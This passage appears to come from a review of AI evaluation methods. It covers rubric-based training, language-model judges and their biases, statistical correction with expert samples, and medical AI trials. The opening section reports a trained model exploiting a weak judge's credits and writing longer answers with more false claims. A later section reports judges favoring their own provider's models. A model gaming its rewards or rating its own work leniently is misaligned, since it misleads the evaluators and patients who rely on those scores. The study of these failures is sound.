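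To measure judging errors, they looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, all three reference judges rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. Performance also declined on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

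A better judge did not solve the problem of what the rubric left out. On the medical questions, the researchers compared answers from the model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the original model. When the reference judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 7:

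| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

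No physician compared the answers in this experiment, so the evidence that they got worse comes entirely from other models. The researchers ran each setup only once, on a small model. HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a milder version of the imbalance in the machine-generated rubrics, with 76% of their weight on presence. The trained model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of the run, so if the judges without a rubric were right, the physicians' criteria did not reflect the decline either.

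Several papers from 2026 propose defenses. *Rubric Dropout* describes hiding some of the criteria at each training step, so that the list the model optimizes against keeps changing. *RubricArmor* describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training. Hiding or regrouping criteria can make a list harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody thought of.

### The objection from tacit knowledge

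That limit is the core of Al-Dahle's objection to rubrics. In his VentureBeat essay, he also argues that the deeper part of expertise is a felt sense that something is off, which people have to experience before they can write it down. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. He is therefore claiming both that rubric authors leave things out and, more boldly, that some of what experts know will not fit in a rubric at all.

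If either claim is true, experts should recognize good work more reliably when they choose the better of two answers than when they fill in a rubric. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They instructed a model to write each output at an excellent, good or intermediate level, so that neither method defined quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs against an expert-written rubric or chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs.

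The choices recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The correlations make the difference between the two methods look larger than it was for single judgments. Lawyers favored the higher-quality output in 66.9% of direct choices, and that output got the higher rubric score in 54.2% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. The correlations pool about 17 judgments for each pair of levels in a task, and pooling magnifies a small advantage. If 17 independent judgments are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but at 54% each, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

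Length accounts for much of the remaining advantage. The better outputs were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker ones to reverse the length difference and asked lawyers to choose again. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the direct choices' 17-percentage-point advantage over chance. That would leave about 6 points, close to the rubrics' 4, although the researchers did not correct the rubric scores for length in the same way. Length may also be a legitimate part of quality in legal work, where treating exceptions carefully takes space.

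Other details of the study support the modest claim more than the bold one. In about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria, outputs from different levels earned the same points, so the rubrics mostly covered things that did not distinguish them. But the most experienced lawyers gained the least from choosing freely, and they should have gained the most if tacit knowledge were the main reason that direct choices did better. All eight model judges in the study also did better with direct comparisons, despite having no experience of legal practice, so comparing two things may simply be easier than scoring one.

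The evidence from medicine is weaker. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians choose between answers from four AI systems. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, over three general models, both on real clinical questions and on 187 questions from HealthBench. Feng and colleagues contrast this with work by Vishwanath and colleagues, in which 12 physicians scored answers one at a time on a standardized scale and general models did better. These results don't establish that rubrics got the order wrong, because the two studies also used different questions and different kinds of graders, and Feng and colleagues calculated no rubric scores of their own. OpenEvidence also ran their survey and paid the participants, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished.

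Their results also show that direct choice is an imperfect standard. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, so direct choices may need a length correction, as HealthBench did.

### Replies to the objection

One way to address the complaint that rubrics apply the same assumptions to every case is to write criteria for each question, as HealthBench's physicians did. This is not enough by itself, because the rubrics in the lawyers' study were also specific to each task, and a second group of legal experts had reviewed them.

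A more promising reply is to draw criteria from cases where experts disagree with the rubric. When an expert prefers an answer with the lower rubric score, someone can ask why and add the reason to the rubric. The expert may well be able to name a fault when comparing two answers side by side, even if they could not have listed it in advance. Some researchers already have models do a version of this during training, by comparing pairs of answers and turning the differences into new criteria. For expert work, Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform a direct comparison of answers rather than to produce a score.

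Developers can also revise rubrics regularly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes how OpenAI has physicians review its models' outputs, identify ways they fail and develop new criteria. The length correction in HealthBench Professional is a small example of such a revision, since it penalizes a fault that the original scoring did not.

These replies weaken the bold claim. Some expert knowledge may be impossible to put into words, but the lawyers' study does not show this, and experts may later write a criterion for a fault that now seems impossible to describe. The modest claim still holds. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a criterion for it, and training can push a model toward faults that nobody has noticed yet. So while a rubric is used for training, experts need to keep reading the model's new answers without relying on the rubric.

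## Language models as judges, corrected by a sample of expert grades

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a language model decided whether each answer met them. A model judge can also work without a rubric, by scoring an answer on a scale or picking the better of two. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems, represents a judge as a function that takes a piece of work x and a context C and returns a verdict. The context contains whatever the judge should base its verdict on, such as instructions, criteria or a reference answer.

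A language model judge can grade ten thousand answers, which no panel of experts could do in a reasonable time. Only a comparison with expert grades can show whether the judge is right. A random sample of expert grades can also correct the judge's average grade, but this reduces the number of expert grades needed by less than one might hope.

### Prompting a judge

Most judges are off-the-shelf models that get their task from a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, of which 132 relied on prompting. Only ten trained the judge for its task, and only six gave it guidelines, patient records or other outside material to check answers against. Ninety used an OpenAI model as a judge, sometimes alongside others.

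Feng and colleagues used a fairly typical prompt in their study of medical questions. They told the model to act as an expert US physician and to judge the answers for use by a physician, not a patient. They gave it a question and two answers, labeled A and B, and asked it to compare them separately on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They told it to call a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable, and to return only its verdicts, in a format a program could read.

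Other prompts include a few graded examples or an instruction to reason before giving a verdict. Some newer judges also check the work first, for example by running code.

### Order, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favor one because of where it appears. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and to distrust a preference that changes with the order. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports how susceptible several models were to 12 biases, with higher scores meaning more bias. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 46 for order and 41 for length, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 10 and 11. The two biases don't always occur together. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 9 for order but 31 for length, while Kimi-K2 scored 25 for order and 13 for length. All of these models are well behind the current ones, so the exact scores matter less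 than the fact that passing a check for one bias is weak evidence of passing a check for another.

Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a case where the correction made a judge less accurate. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries scored by humans, longer summaries tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.79). The judge recovered 52% of the top summaries before the correction and 43% after. The correction helped on another dataset, where the human judges did not favor length. The paper therefore recommends checking against a small set of trusted labels before correcting anything.

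Self-preference means that a judge favors its own answers or those of related models. It is easy to confuse with leniency, since a judge that passes nearly everything will also pass its own work. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tried to separate the two. Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and tested whether four models noticed the gap or answered confidently anyway. A judge from each of the four providers then graded all 200 answers, producing 800 verdicts.

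Judges favored their own provider's model, even after an adjustment for each judge's leniency and each model's overall quality. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 percentage points, and leaving out its own provider's judge changed which model looked safest. The statistical test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings and gave a p-value of about 0.04. That is the lowest value the test could give (1/24), but four providers is a very small sample.

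Judges are also somewhat inconsistent. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts under ordinary random sampling. Averaging repeated judgments reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't correct a preference that the judge shows every time.

### Judges and physicians on real clinical questions

The study by Feng and colleagues, discussed in the section on rubrics, is also one of the best tests of model judges against specialists. Its main dataset, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians asked the clinical tool OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. 149 physicians made 1,156 blinded comparisons between answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty.

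The physicians' verdicts were within one step of each other on the five-step scale 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the dimension. The study counted these as agreement, but two people picking steps at random would agree 52% of the time by that standard. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. The paper calls the range from 0.23 to 0.38 "moderate to high", which seems to overstate the agreement.

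Feng and colleagues then had the three general models judge the same pairs, with the answers shown as plain text and the names hidden. They compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They also tried a jury, which pools the verdicts of several judges.

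| Judge | Average rank correlation with physicians | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

The last column is a conversion of the correlations into something easier to picture. Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across the five dimensions, and guessing would get about 15 of them right. (This assumes that the reported average covers all five dimensions and that no systems tied, which fits the published values.)

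GPT-5.5 did worse than guessing largely because it rated its own answers highly, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians had ranked it last on every dimension. The jury also failed, although pooling is a common remedy for the quirks of a single judge. These judges presumably made too many of the same mistakes for pooling to help.

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but went wrong on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have missed the best system on at least one dimension, however, because a judge that put the right system first on every dimension would have at least 15 pairs right, and both had fewer.

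A correlation over four systems is a crude measure and can penalize a judge unfairly. On accuracy, for example, the physicians' wins minus losses came to −1.5 percentage points for Claude and −2.1 for Gemini, with an uncertainty of about eight points on each. A judge that reversed these two was counted wrong on that pair, even though they were in effect tied. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with more.

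OpenEvidence, whose own product was under evaluation, supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the participants. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, the product's wins minus losses were 33.8 points among physicians with accounts and 22.6 among those without. Familiarity may therefore explain some of its lead, but probably not most of it.

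This also affects the judges' scores, because the physicians' ranking is the standard they are measured against. If the physicians favored OpenEvidence more than it deserved, a judge without that bias would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

### Lenient verdicts and different reasons

Results for model judges look better in the wider medical literature. Li and colleagues report a median agreement with human experts of 0.83 across 13 studies, and describe it as often moderate to strong but highly variable between tasks. However, a single agreement figure doesn't show which way the judge errs or why it reached its verdict.

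Afrasyab had two independent clinicians grade 50 of the answers to the shortened conversations. The four language-model judges credited between 66% and 84% of these answers with handling the missing information properly. The stricter clinician credited 52% and the other 70%, so the gap depends a good deal on which clinician the judges are compared with. Three of the judges were also clearly more lenient than the majority of a panel made up of Afrasyab and the two clinicians.

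Most of the deletions broke off in the middle of a word, and some left a question that a model could still answer. But among the 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing, the average gap between the judges and the panel grew from 21 to 29 points. So the judges' leniency does not seem to come from the badly cut questions.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language-model judges whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important, and compared the results with clinicians' notes on what was missing. Of the answers that both the judge and the clinician called incomplete, only 24.6% had fully matching reasons. In one mismatch, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted a mention of preeclampsia and other reasons not to exercise.

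Even the judges' verdicts were poor. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, a judge had a 49% to 66% chance of scoring the complete one higher, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with a judge's help, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, no fewer than if they had picked answers at random. When a judge wrongly passed an answer, it had usually failed to detect the omission at all.

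These results cover two 70-billion-parameter open-weight models and GPT-5 Mini, none of which is close to the current frontier. The reference verdicts for the HealthBench questions also came partly from a model, GPT-4.1, which checked the answers against the physicians' criteria. Omissions are still a plausible weak point, because a judge can check a false claim in the text but can detect a missing warning only if it has the knowledge to expect it.

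A judge that gives correct grades for the wrong reasons is good enough for someone who only wants a pass rate, as long as the grades stay correct. But a developer who uses its comments to improve a model will fix the wrong faults.

### Where judges do match experts

In some studies, model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, had models propose formulas for scientific data and used other models to grade the proposals. For each of three kinds of judgment, they compared the judges with the majority verdict of five domain experts on 135 items. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on whether a formula respected scientific constraints, 0.84 on whether it had the right structure and 0.77 on whether a model had merely recalled a published formula. All three values fell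 within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

The comparison slightly favors the judges, because a majority of five experts is more reliable than any one expert. If the experts and the judge each err 15% of the time, independently, the judge will agree with the majority about 83% of the time, while two experts will agree with each other about 75% of the time. A judge can therefore look better than the experts when it is only as good as one of them. Even so, kappas around 0.8 are far higher than any in the medical studies.

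The difference probably lies in what the judges had to do. The judge checking scientific constraints had a fixed list of requirements from published papers and could run code to see whether a formula broke any of them. It could check structure by comparing the formula with the correct one. Experts had already made the hard decisions. The judges in Real-POCQi had to decide for themselves what makes a clinical answer useful, and the judges of completeness had to know what was missing. HealthBench's graders fall in between because physicians had written the criteria, but applying them still took some interpretation.

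GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has no such fixed standard. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or nearly 2,000 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

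An automated grader based on GPT-5, built as a cheaper alternative to expert grading, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one verdict was a tie and the other was not. Random verdicts with no ties would agree about half the time, so the five-point gap leaves the grader with about three quarters of the experts' margin over chance.

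The grader was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. It agreed with experts most on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. This is a problem because the grader's main use would be to grade the newest models. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI published the grader as an experimental service and did not consider it a full substitute for experts.

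In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a judge only if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. This is a reasonable rule, but it needs a decent sample, since with very few expert grades almost any judge will pass. For their own application, a coach for dental hygiene students, they had compared judges with one another but had not yet compared them with experts, and they warn that judges can agree and still all be wrong.

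### Correcting the average

A biased judge can still be useful if someone measures the bias. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, has the judge grade everything and experts grade a random sample:

estimate = (judge's average on all outputs) + (average of expert grade minus judge grade in the sample)

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs and the judge passes 80% of them. Experts grade 200 outputs chosen at random. In this sample the judge passes 82% and the experts pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 68%.

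How precise is this? If the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of the sample, the 200 outputs must divide as follows:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 132 | 32 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 28 |

The uncertainty has two sources. One is chance variation in the judge's average, which is tiny with 10,000 outputs. The other is chance variation in the measured correction, which rests on only 200. The difference between the two grades is −1 for 32 outputs, +1 for eight and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856. The variance of the estimate is then

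0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + 0.1856 / 200 = 0.000016 + 0.000928 = 0.000944

which gives a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. Using the 200 expert grades alone would give an estimate of 70%, a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 / 200 = 0.00105 and a standard error of about 3.2 points. The ratio of the two variances is 1.11, so with the judge's help the 200 expert grades are worth about 222. Ten thousand judge grades have saved the experts 22.

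The formula gives the judge's information full weight even when the judge is noisy, so it can be improved somewhat. A tuned version takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' own average, using the weight that minimizes the variance. In this example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.57, which gives a result of 68.9%. With the 200 expert grades, this estimate is as precise as one from about 260 expert grades alone.

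Grading more outputs with the same judge would barely improve the estimate, since the judge's term makes up less than 2% of the variance. A better judge would help a lot. If it passed 72% of outputs and disagreed with the experts on only 4%, the 200 expert grades would give an estimate about as precise as 960 expert grades alone, even without tuning.

The case for the correction, however, rests on accuracy rather than on saving labor. Without it, the judge's 80% would be reported with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points but would probably be off by more than 10.

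*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another way to use the same 200 grades. It corrects the judge's pass rate using the judge's sensitivity, the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad outputs it fails. Here sensitivity is 132/140, or 94%, and specificity is 28/60, or 47%. The judge passed 80% of all outputs, which is the rate expected if 65% of them are good, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The difference from the earlier estimate of 68% is within sampling error.

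*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a related method called DSL on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the right answer than a small expert sample alone. DSL did better overall but was less consistent across datasets.

All of these methods need a random sample. If experts grade only the outputs that look doubtful, the measured bias will not apply to the rest. The methods also treat the expert's grade as the truth, so an error that experts share ends up in the corrected figure.

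### Why each model needs its own correction

Measuring a judge's bias once and reusing the result would be much cheaper. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) did something like this for second opinions on difficult medical cases. It calibrated a judge with physicians' ratings on 110 cases, then used the judge to grade 3,040 reports on 190 others. This approach assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new reports.

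The assumption is risky when the new outputs come from a better model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly it can fail. In one scenario, the judge's own answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and several models get everything right that the judge gets right, plus some of the questions it gets wrong. A model loses a point for each of these extra correct answers because the key is wrong there, so the judge ranks the models in the reverse order of their ability.

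A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with experts 85% of the time, the pass rate it gives a model can be off by as much as 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, only a difference of more than 30 points between two models would be safe to report. Leading models usually differ by a few points, so agreement would have to be around 99% to guarantee the right order. Real judges' errors are rarely that extreme, but confirming this for a new model requires expert grades for that model.

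### The factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much expert grading a judge can save when each model gets a fresh sample of expert grades. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good, then no correction method can make the sample worth more than one twice its size, no matter how many outputs the judge grades.

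The argument has two steps. The first is a proof that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is the best possible unbiased method in this setting. It multiplies the value of the expert grades by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. The second is a proof that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model it grades.

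An example makes the second step easier to see. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are good, and that a judge agrees with the experts on 900 of them. The judge's 100 errors can take different forms:

| The judge's errors | Outputs it fails | Truly bad ones among them | Most that 200 expert grades can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 200 | 100 | 360 |
| 50 false alarms, 50 misses | 100 | 50 | about 250 |
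| 100 misses | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The judge in the last row passes everything, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time but is useless for finding bad outputs. The judge in the first row catches every bad output, but half of the outputs it flags are good, so experts still have to check which ones are bad. The factor in that row is twice the model's pass rate, so it approaches two only as the pass rate approaches 100%.

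The theorem assumes that grades are pass or fail, that experts grade a random sample, and that the method is unbiased without assuming anything in advance about how the judge errs. Its most important condition is that the judge is no better than the model it grades, which is a reasonable assumption at the frontier only when judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

The worked example above falls outside the theorem because the judge agrees with the experts 80% of the time and only 70% of the outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit that covers it. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2/ε. Here ε is 20/30, so the limit is three, and 200 grades could be worth at most 600. The actual figure of 260 is much lower because the judge caught fewer than half of the bad outputs.

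The gains were also modest in their experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a comparison of chatbots, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With a large Llama model as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for a somewhat weaker model, but it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. The theorem applies whatever the models, but how often its main condition holds depends on which models are used.

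The limit may not apply when the judge is far more accurate than the model it grades. That can happen when checking is much easier than doing, as some hope will be true of model graders of proofs, or when the judge is trained specially for a task with plenty of expert labels. Sampling more heavily from some kinds of output than others can also help, although it rarely gained more than a factor of two in their tests.

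Newer work mostly refines the estimates without overturning the theorem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the exact variance of the basic estimator from the judge's two error rates, so an evaluator can predict how much expert grading a given judge will save before hiring anyone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. This can in principle beat the theorem's factor of two, which applies only to methods that assume nothing about the judge. But the evaluator has to supply those limits, and if they are wrong, the estimate will be too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* points out that correcting the final score and improving the judge are complementary, because a better judge makes the correction more precise.

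Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among experts, because no judge can predict the part of an expert's verdict that another expert would not have given. If we assume for simplicity that every verdict is a win or a loss and that both are equally common, GDPval's figures show the size of this limit. A grader that agrees with an expert 65.7% of the time would make 200 expert comparisons about as informative as 220. Using a second human expert as the grader, who agrees with the first 70.8% of the time, would raise that only to about 240. Having several experts grade each output in the sample would make the reference steadier, but would require several grades per output.

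## Patient outcomes as a check on expert grades

Even a corrected model judge inherits any mistakes its experts share. In medicine, evaluators can sometimes catch these mistakes by waiting to see what happens to the patients.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI developers should check expert grades against patient outcomes far more. In the 1990s, evidence-based medicine began basing treatment decisions less on individual experts' opinions and more on recorded results. Kaul and Khurshid think AI developers have gone back to opinion by training models on publications and guidelines and scoring them on agreement with clinicians. Like Silver and Sutton, they object that such scores can hardly reveal when a model surpasses its graders' knowledge.

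A patient outcome can replace an expert's grade if it arrives soon enough to be useful, happens often enough to measure, and can be compared with outcomes in similar patients treated without the AI. Breast screening comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Enrollment ran from April 2021 to December 2022.

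The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Researchers can count these cancers, which screening did not catch, without grading anyone's reading. A pathologist must still confirm each cancer, but Elmore's pathologists rarely misdiagnosed invasive cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. The first row of the table comes from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

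| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support was worse than standard reading by more than 20%. The ratio of interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support met that standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening* with the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support, but that difference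 could easily be chance. The reduction in labor is much clearer, since radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found with AI support. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI support had found only 5.0 cancers per 1,000 with the same lower interval-cancer rate, sensitivity would have been about 76%. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would presumably have been detected later or never. They were mostly small, invasive and node-negative, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit, but this is an expert judgment about what the outcome means. Deaths from breast cancer would be a better test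 but would take many more years to measure.

Not all interval cancers are reading errors, because some tumors are invisible at screening or grow afterward. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the mammograms from 119 interval cancers in a Swiss program. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37, or 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a similar review of 46 cases, radiologists called 17% clear misses and 41% truly negative, with fainter signs in the rest. If the Swiss proportion held in MASAI, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were potential misses, and even a reader who caught everything visible to a radiologist would not have caught the other 64. Separating the misses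 from the other cases also requires radiologists, who have the advantage of knowing that a cancer was there.

### Physicians' grades and patients' reports in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) used both expert grades and patients' own reports to study AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the tool sends it to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

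Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale without knowing who had the tool. The bottom two grades counted as errors. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't.

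Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and Penda got no response from about 60% of patients. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to go to another clinic or a pharmacy.

The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were still unwell. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, so a call may miss most errors. The physicians may also have been strict, or have graded the record more than the care, since they saw only the records. By the end of the study, notes had a median of 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the group without it. The physicians'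 agreement on which visits contained errors was poor (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement would only have made the measured improvement smaller, but a shared preference for fuller notes could account for part of it.

Patients were less likely to report seeking care elsewhere when physicians judged that they had received inappropriate medication (7.9%) than when all their medication was judged appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met. The comparison was not planned in advance, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it points to a risk in Silver and Sutton's proposal to draw rewards from consequences. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere might learn to prescribe drugs they don't need.

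OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician graders and took part in the analysis.

### The 2026 randomized trial

A separate team then tested AI Consult in a trial whose main outcome was what happened to patients. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes it as one of the first randomized trials of its kind. It is probably the strongest trial of a language model in care published in 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study's design.

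The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then decided, independently and without knowing the patient's group, whether each reported event met the definition and was related to the original visit. The outcome therefore still depended on expert judgment, but the experts judged events after the visit instead of the quality of the advice.

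Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result whose direction depends on it is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely and a modest one is possible.

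As in the earlier study, experts graded the records higher with the tool. Across 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the trial found no difference in how often officers diagnosed hypertension or prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever. The antibiotic comparison included few patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

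The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates in the two groups. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients per group and 4,600 in total. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so they increased the sample by 50%, and they also allowed for losing 10% of patients. These adjustments bring the total to about 7,700, but their target was 9,000.

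The same allowances apply to every row of the table. The first row uses error rates similar to those in the study by Korom and colleagues, and the last row uses roughly the rate of deaths and hospital admissions in the trial.

| Event | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
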